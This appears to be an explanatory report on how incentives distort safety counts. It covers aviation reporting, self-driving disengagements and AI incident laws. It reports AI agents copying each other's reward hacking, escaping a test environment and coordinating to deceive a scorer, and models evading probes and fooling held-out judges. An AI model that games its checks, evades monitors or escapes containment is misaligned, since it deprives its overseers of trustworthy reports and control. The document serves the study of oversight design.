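Bad scores sometimes stop a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up revenue and time by withholding the model, rather than just relabelling the result or adjusting the test.

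The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and has the best score in Gray Swan's ranking. This is roughly the situation METR described, with a developer's models going from conspicuous cheating to almost none in five months. METR and Gray Swan used different tests, so nobody can calculate how far the cheating fell. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, but once a company has shelved one model over its test results, everyone working on the next one knows that those results decide whether it will be released. Gray Swan's private scenarios offer some protection against a model that behaves well only on OpenAI's own tests, but less against one that behaves well only when a scenario looks like a test.

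### Agents that copy each other

Most tests examine one agent at a time, while companies increasingly use agents in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents who rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat:

| What the agent had seen | Share who cheated |
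|---|---|
| A teammate's cheat that had been accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |

Agents also carried the habit over to new work. They were given a new problem and an empty record of teammates' attempts. Of those who had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those who had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The network results alone would not prove that cheating spreads, since neighbours might share some other reason to cheat. But in other experiments, Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, and the agents' behaviour still changed.

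A low rate of cheating by individual agents can become a high rate in a team. Suppose an agent cheats in 1 percent of solo runs. In a team of 50, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one agent cheats without copying another. If the others see it and half of them copy it, about a fifth of the team will cheat on average, which is 20 times the solo rate.

Something similar happened on a larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, many about ways to deceive the test's scorer. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI's teams had noticed agents breaking out of test environments as early as May. Those earlier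 breakouts were near misses, and noticing them did not prevent the larger incident in July.

### Self-driving cars and their disengagements

The longest public record of developers reporting their own AI systems' failures is for self-driving cars. From 2014, California required companies testing these cars on public roads to report disengagements, which are cases where the self-driving system shuts off because it has failed or the test driver has to take over immediately for safety. Each company reported its disengagements and miles driven every year, and journalists used these figures to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

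The companies decided which takeovers had been necessary for safety. Google's first report covered 424,331 miles and listed 341 disengagements, of which 272 were system failures and 69 were cases in which the driver had to take over. Its cars left self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, but Google considered most of these disengagements routine and did not report them. It then simulated the 69 cases without the driver's intervention and found that the car would have hit something in 13 of them. Depending on the definition, Google could have reported 13 events, 69, 341 or many thousands.

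Some reported improvements were hard to believe. Baidu, a Chinese company, reported one disengagement per 206 miles in 2018 and one per 18,050 miles in 2019. That put it ahead of Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, which reported one per 13,200 miles or so. Baidu's cars may have improved, but the company could also have chosen easier roads or defined disengagements more narrowly. Its 2019 figure is also based on only 6 disengagements, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles. Even with identical definitions and roads, Baidu's underlying rate might have been worse than Waymo's.

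Kyle Vogt, a founder of the self-driving company Cruise, argued in 2020 that disengagements don't show whether a car is ready for the public, and called the idea that they do a myth. A company that tests in a crowded city centre will have more disengagements than one that tests on quiet suburban roads, even if its cars are better. Ranking companies by disengagements also gave them a reason to discourage test drivers from taking over. This could make testing more dangerous, because a crash is more likely if the driver waits another second before taking the wheel.

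California also required companies to report collisions within ten days. Collisions are rarer than disengagements, but companies have less room to interpret them, and other drivers and the police may know about them too. The disengagement reports covered only test vehicles, so they became less informative as companies moved from testing to carrying passengers commercially. In 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing them with reports of more specific events, such as system failures and cars that stop and block traffic. That would leave less to each company's judgement, though the company would still have to decide what counts as a failure.

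### Laws on reporting AI incidents

California and New York have since adopted reporting rules for developers of the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
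| Largest fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million |

California's law penalises a large developer for failing to report an incident, making false statements about its risks, or breaking its own published safety framework. New York's law also fines developers for breaching its duties, such as the duty to report. Neither law fines a developer merely because an incident happened, whereas a bonus for low injury counts depends on how many injuries are recorded. California also keeps individual reports out of its public records and plans to publish only anonymous totals, so a developer that reports honestly should lose fewer customers than if its reports were public.

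Reporting can still be costly. An incident report may reveal that the developer broke its own framework, which is punishable, or give injured people grounds to sue. Suppose a developer expects a report to cost it $20 million in legal fees and lost business. A $1 million fine would not make reporting cheaper than concealment, even if the state were certain to discover the concealment. New York's law applies to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, so the fine is under 0.2 percent of that revenue. Fear of scandal is probably a stronger incentive than the fine. California's whistleblower protections also help, because they raise the chance that somebody will reveal a concealed incident.

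The definitions also leave out most near misses. In California, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk is materially greater. An agent that breaks out of a test environment and steals answers may not qualify, although an investigator would want to know about that kind of precursor.

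### What outsiders cannot check

The inspectors of American hospitals found harmful events independently and then checked how many the hospitals had recorded. Nobody has done this for AI developers, so the share of harmful events they record is unknown. One public collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 incidents that users have described online, including 622 destructive actions and 217 cases of reward hacking. An AI model sorted the reports, and nobody has verified them. Users are also much more likely to notice a deleted folder than a program that passes its tests by cheating, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common each problem is.

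OpenAI has been accused of being slow to disclose that its agents had used an obscure German wiki as a message board. Reuters' sources claimed that the company had known for weeks, according to TechSpot. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and said that it had cooperated with outside experts in good faith. Allegations about one incident are not evidence of how often developers delay disclosure.

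Researchers have surveyed carpenters, nurses and sailors about why they leave events out of the record, but there is no comparable survey of the engineers who decide whether an AI agent's action was an incident or a harmless mistake. Outsiders also seldom know whether those engineers' bonuses or promotions depend on a model passing its safety tests.

Developers could disclose how many versions they tested before choosing one. A good score from the only version tested is much better evidence of safety than the same score from the best of 50 versions.

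## Reporting and training designs that keep the signal

People distort a count when they benefit from changing it. An organisation can remove that benefit, or check events independently so the count is harder to distort. American aviation has taken the first approach for fifty years by sending reports to an agency that cannot punish anyone. AI developers are trying versions of both approaches, but there is less evidence about how well they work.

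### Reports to an agency that cannot punish

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning those at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

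The FAA responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since April 1976. Pilots, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else can report a mistake or a hazard. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how the system protects them. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved, and returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name without keeping a copy. The FAA may not ask who filed a report or use it to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a pilot's mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if:

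- the violation was not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days.

NASA does not protect reports of accidents and crimes, and passes them to investigators with the names attached. Withholding protection probably loses little information about accidents, which are hard to hide.

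The waiver gives even a selfish pilot a reason to report. Suppose a pilot drifts from the assigned altitude and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the FAA will find out and impose a suspension that costs $10,000 in lost pay. Staying silent has an expected cost of $500, which the pilot can avoid by spending half an hour on a report. If the FAA could never find out, the waiver would be worth nothing, and the system would depend on the pilot's wish to help.

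Protection is only part of what makes people report. Van der Schaaf and Kanse cite five conditions for reporting from the psychologist James Reason: protection from discipline, confidentiality, a collecting agency separate from the regulator, quick and useful feedback, and an easy form. The Dutch chemical plant they studied protected its operators, but they still didn't report errors they saw nothing to learn from. ASRS tries to show reporters that their reports matter by publishing anonymous extracts in a monthly newsletter, which gets over 1.5 million reads a year.

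### Why the number of reports is not a safety rate

NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 aviation safety reports a month, compared with about 400 when the programme began, though flying has not become 25 times as dangerous. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, yearly reports fell by 39 percent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when airlines cut flights during the pandemic, and were back up to 106,087 by 2023.

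Dividing the reports by the number of flights would not produce a safety rate either, because nobody knows what share of events people report. Several people may also report the same event, and some may report mainly to get the waiver. NASA doesn't check whether most reports are accurate. The FAA therefore advises against using them to measure trends, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

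A smaller programme had the same difficulty. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) received 210 reports from its members in January 2025 and 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists several possible explanations, including the season, safer flying and less willingness to report. The foundation's next review shows that reports of events other people also knew about, such as declared emergencies, fell from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to below 30 in later quarters. Underreporting is a less likely explanation for that fall, because a pilot gains little by staying silent about an emergency that controllers have already heard on the radio.

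Once NASA has returned the strip, the report is anonymous and nobody can ask the reporter another question. NASA also has no authority to correct the hazards it learns about, so it has sent more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports, to organisations that do. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could overlook in bad weather. NASA's examples show that alerts can lead to repairs, but not how often they do.

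### Penalising concealment more than the event

The FAA's waiver removes the penalty for an honest mistake, which also removes some of the incentive to avoid it. Pilots have other strong reasons to avoid mistakes, but a factory manager who works far from the machinery may not. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied how an authority can encourage people to report their own harmful acts while still deterring those acts. In their scheme, anyone who reports pays slightly less than the penalty they could expect if they stayed silent.

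In the earlier example, preventing an event cost a manager 2,000 and the penalty for concealment was 5,000. Suppose the chance of discovery is 50 percent and there is no bonus. Staying silent then has an expected cost of 2,500. The manager's choices depend on the charge for an event that the manager reports:

| Charge for a reported event | If an event happens, the manager | Is prevention worth 2,000? |
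|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reports it | No |
| 2,250 | Reports it | Yes |
| 5,000 | Keeps quiet | Yes |

Only the middle charge produces both prevention and honest reports. It has to satisfy

cost of prevention < charge for a reported event < chance of discovery × penalty for concealment

If the chance of discovery is 5 percent, the expected penalty for not reporting is only 250, so no charge can satisfy both conditions. The company can still get reports by charging less than 250, but it will need another way to encourage prevention.

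Kaplow and Shavell identify two further advantages. People who report pay a known amount instead of gambling on whether they will be caught, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk. The authority also saves money because it doesn't have to detect those who come forward. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 firms, 300 of which have had a leak. To keep the chance of discovery at 50 percent, it has to inspect 500 firms. If the 300 firms report their leaks, it needs to inspect only half of the other 700, or 350. Those inspections would find no leaks, but the regulator would have to continue them because firms would otherwise have no reason to report.

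If a report also exposes the manager to 1,000 in legal fees, reporting costs 3,250 and silence becomes cheaper again. A heavy penalty for concealment can also fall on people who never noticed the event or honestly thought it too minor to report, so it works best for clearly defined events that are hard to overlook. For a near miss with a 1 percent chance of discovery, the expected penalty for silence is only 50, so the charge for reporting one should be close to zero. The FAA's waiver follows the same logic.

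### Automatic records and random audits

Both designs depend on someone choosing to report. Automatic recording removes that choice, as it did when software recorded planes flying too close together. It can also be more accurate. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. But recorder data cannot show why a crew misunderstood an instruction, so airlines still need the pilots' accounts.

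Someone also has to analyse the records. In March 2026 the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA had no integrated approach to analysing runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* reports nine serious incursions in fiscal 2024, so a 44 percent increase implies 13 in 2025. If the underlying rate had stayed at nine a year, chance alone would produce 13 or more in about one year in eight, so even accurate counts of rare events make a poor yearly target.

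A company that cannot record everything can audit a random sample. Suppose a building firm films its cranes, and independent reviewers watch 200 randomly chosen hours of footage. They find 40 near misses, of which 26 are in the site's log. This suggests that about 65 percent of near misses are reported, with a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points. If the log has 520 near misses for the year, the true number is probably between 650 and 1,040. The firm could repeat the audit each year to see whether a falling count reflects less danger or less reporting.

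Reviewers must choose the hours at random for this estimate to work. If they choose only the busiest shifts, they will find more near misses per hour, but crews on those shifts may report an unusually high or low share of them. Random audits also give every crew a reason to report, because crews that do not know which hours reviewers will watch cannot behave differently during them. This incentive weakens if audits are very rare or if the firm does nothing about the missing reports it finds.

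A confidential survey is cheaper than filming. Van der Schaaf and Kanse, who ran a diary study at the chemical plant, suggested repeating the study once the plant had encouraged people to report their own errors, to see whether attitudes had changed.

But surveys have errors too. When researchers asked American pilots about their previous 60 days, some said they had flown 400 to 600 hours, or about 7 to 10 hours a day. The National Academies found these answers implausible and saw an equally serious problem with the counts of safety events. Careless answers distort counts of rare events the most. If one pilot in 1,000 has had an engine failure and one in 200 mistakenly reports one, false reports will outnumber true ones by five to one.

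### Rewarding repairs

An employer can also reward what people do after a report. A crew might earn its bonus by investigating near misses and fixing their causes, regardless of how many it reports. This does more to keep reports useful than to keep their number up. It also gives workers a reason to report a loose guardrail, because somebody will be rewarded for repairing it.

There is little direct evidence on such rewards. Of the six studies of incentive programmes that GAO found, only one, by Lauver and Lester, tested whether rewarding safe behaviour affected the reporting of injuries and near misses. It found no effect, but it relied on workers' perceptions of reporting. None of the six measured whether anyone completed more repairs or gamed a repair target. GAO's review found stronger evidence for good safety management in general, which had a positive effect in 16 of 21 studies.

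A crew could game a repair target by replacing 20 faded signs in the time it would take to rebuild one unsafe staircase, or by marking a job complete without doing it. An employer can reward the best suggestion rather than the number of suggestions, as one manufacturer in GAO's survey did each month, but someone then has to judge which is best. The same manufacturer gave workers a lunch when no injury had caused anyone to miss work.

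Repairs are a better target than near misses in one respect, because they usually leave something that an inspector can check months later. If a site claims 200 repairs and 20 of them never happened, an inspector who checks 20 claims at random has almost a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the false ones. The inspector would also have to judge whether the site had chosen important hazards to repair, which is harder to do from a sample.

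### Repairing the task that an AI model exploits

AI developers can likewise treat detected cheating as a reason to repair the task. If a model replaces the tests for its program, the developer can move the tests to where the model cannot change them. The hack then stops earning points, even if a detector would have missed it.

Suppose ten training tasks each have a different flaw, and a detector recognises the cheating in seven of them. If the developer repairs those seven, the number of flagged hacks falls to zero while three flaws remain. The count makes the improvement look larger than it is, but most of the flaws are gone. If the developer penalised the hacks instead, the model could learn to disguise all ten kinds.

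Wong and colleagues found that no way of using a detector fully prevented cheating without making the model worse at its task, and they warn that better detectors do not replace careful task design. But fixing flawed tasks takes expert time, and a developer may not know how to fix some of them. Although a programmer can protect a set of tests, no simple change stops a grader from preferring a flattering answer.

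When repair is impractical, the developer can drop flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, much as the FAA promises not to punish anyone because of a report. In Wong and colleagues' programming task, dropping the answers flagged by the probe kept the model's internal activity from shifting to evade it, but the model still learned kinds of cheating that the probe had missed from the start. Dropping the answers flagged by the judge did not help.

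### Detectors kept out of training

The detector used in training is a poor way to check whether these measures have worked, because it can suppress cheating while becoming less reliable as a check. Wong and colleagues built a probe from examples of the model's cheating in three earlier training runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe, the model neither learned to cheat nor changed its internal activity to evade the probe. In seven new runs with the training problems in a different order, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the model's internal activity shifted about as much as with an ordinary probe.

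A held-out detector avoids this direct pressure, but it may have the same weaknesses as the one in training. Wong and colleagues tested three held-out judges on the first three runs in which the model had trained against another judge:

| Judge | Loss of accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, used in training | 43% | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, held out | 34% | 19% to 50% |
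| Kimi K2.5, held out | 33% | 14% to 51% |
| GLM 5.1, held out | 30% | 12% to 48% |

The held-out judges lost almost as much accuracy as the judge used in training. One likely reason is that all four were language models that read the same answers with the same instructions. Training against the judge made some persuasive additions more common. For example, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5 to 29 percent. These additions were only weakly associated with the judge's mistakes, so they cannot explain most of the drop in accuracy.

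A better check would work differently from the detector used in training. If that detector reads the answer, the developer could run the original tests or ask a programmer to examine a random sample. Wong and colleagues could measure their judges' losses because they had such a check.

### How a held-out detector wears out

A held-out detector is useless if nobody may act on its results, but when developers do act on them, they create pressure to produce better results. Some actions create much less of this pressure than others.

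Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that the held-out detector flags least. No version has trained against the detector, but the developer is choosing partly for low misbehaviour and partly for misbehaviour that the detector misses. If both vary independently in a bell-shaped pattern, the share of the apparent improvement that is real is

real share = T² ÷ (T² + E²)

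T is the standard deviation of the versions' true misbehaviour rates, and E is the standard deviation of the detector's errors across versions. If both are 1 percentage point, the best-scoring of 20 versions will on average score 2.6 points below the typical version, but its true rate will be only 1.3 points lower. If the typical rate is 10 percent, the developer will see 7.4 percent when the true rate is 8.7 percent.

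The problem grows as the developer repeats the process. Early versions may differ greatly in how much they misbehave, but once the developer has fixed the obvious problems, the remaining differences are more likely to come from the detector's errors:

| Variation in true rates | Variation in detector's errors | Share of improvement that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 point | 80% |
| 1 point | 1 point | 50% |
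| 0.5 points | 1 point | 20% |

If each new version builds on the one that scored best on the detector, gains that come from the detector's errors can accumulate. The detector has then become a target, even though it was never part of a reward. A new detector with different errors would show this, because the chosen version would lose the part of its advantage that came from the old detector's errors.

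This process is still much slower than training against a detector. Choosing one version out of 16 gives the developer at most as much information about the detector as four yes-or-no answers, so ten such choices give at most 40 answers' worth. By comparison, the training process scored about 100,000 answers in each of Wong and colleagues' programming runs. A developer can keep the held-out detector useful for longer by using it only before important decisions and learning only whether a version passed. Engineers who read every flagged answer learn far more about which signs trigger the detector, and may remove those signs without fixing the cause.

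Rotation can help if the detectors miss different kinds of cheating. If each of three detectors misses 30 percent of the kinds, and their misses are independent, only 2.7 percent escape all three. If they all miss the same kinds, 30 percent still escape and rotation doesn't help. Wong and colleagues did not test rotation, but their results suggest that switching between similar judges would offer limited protection. A developer would do better to alternate between different methods and keep at least one in reserve.

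A failed check should also lead to an investigation, so that the developer can find and fix the cause. If the developer instead keeps training new versions until one passes, the check becomes a way to select for evasion, even if it gives only a yes-or-no answer.

### Outside assessors inside the laboratories

Developers under commercial pressure may not keep to such limits. Outside assessors can check whether they do, and two companies have begun letting assessors work in their offices. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

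In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that assessors should not hold shares in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, but that Anthropic can require it to remove sensitive information.

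The first results show why that exception matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing but cannot check it.

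OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November 2026: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on the scope of the work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Two of the assessors have described their plans:

| Assessor | Length | What it will examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls |
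| Transluce | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the closest AI counterpart to an audit of an injury log, a pilot to examine how much misbehaviour OpenAI's own tests miss. Apollo Research's team of six will also examine whether training encourages models to undermine controls, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal this. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the team's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential.

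OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors the same access as employees. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement did not meet Altman's commitment.

Assessors could also control a held-out detector. They could tell the developer only whether a version passed and publish how many versions they had tested, so that the developer could not quietly keep submitting versions until one passed. They would need to see every version and be able to keep the detector secret from the company whose offices they work in. They would also need to know that a bad report would not end their access. NASA's analysts are in a more secure position, because they are not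 allowed to work for the airlines or the FAA, and no airline can cancel the reporting system.
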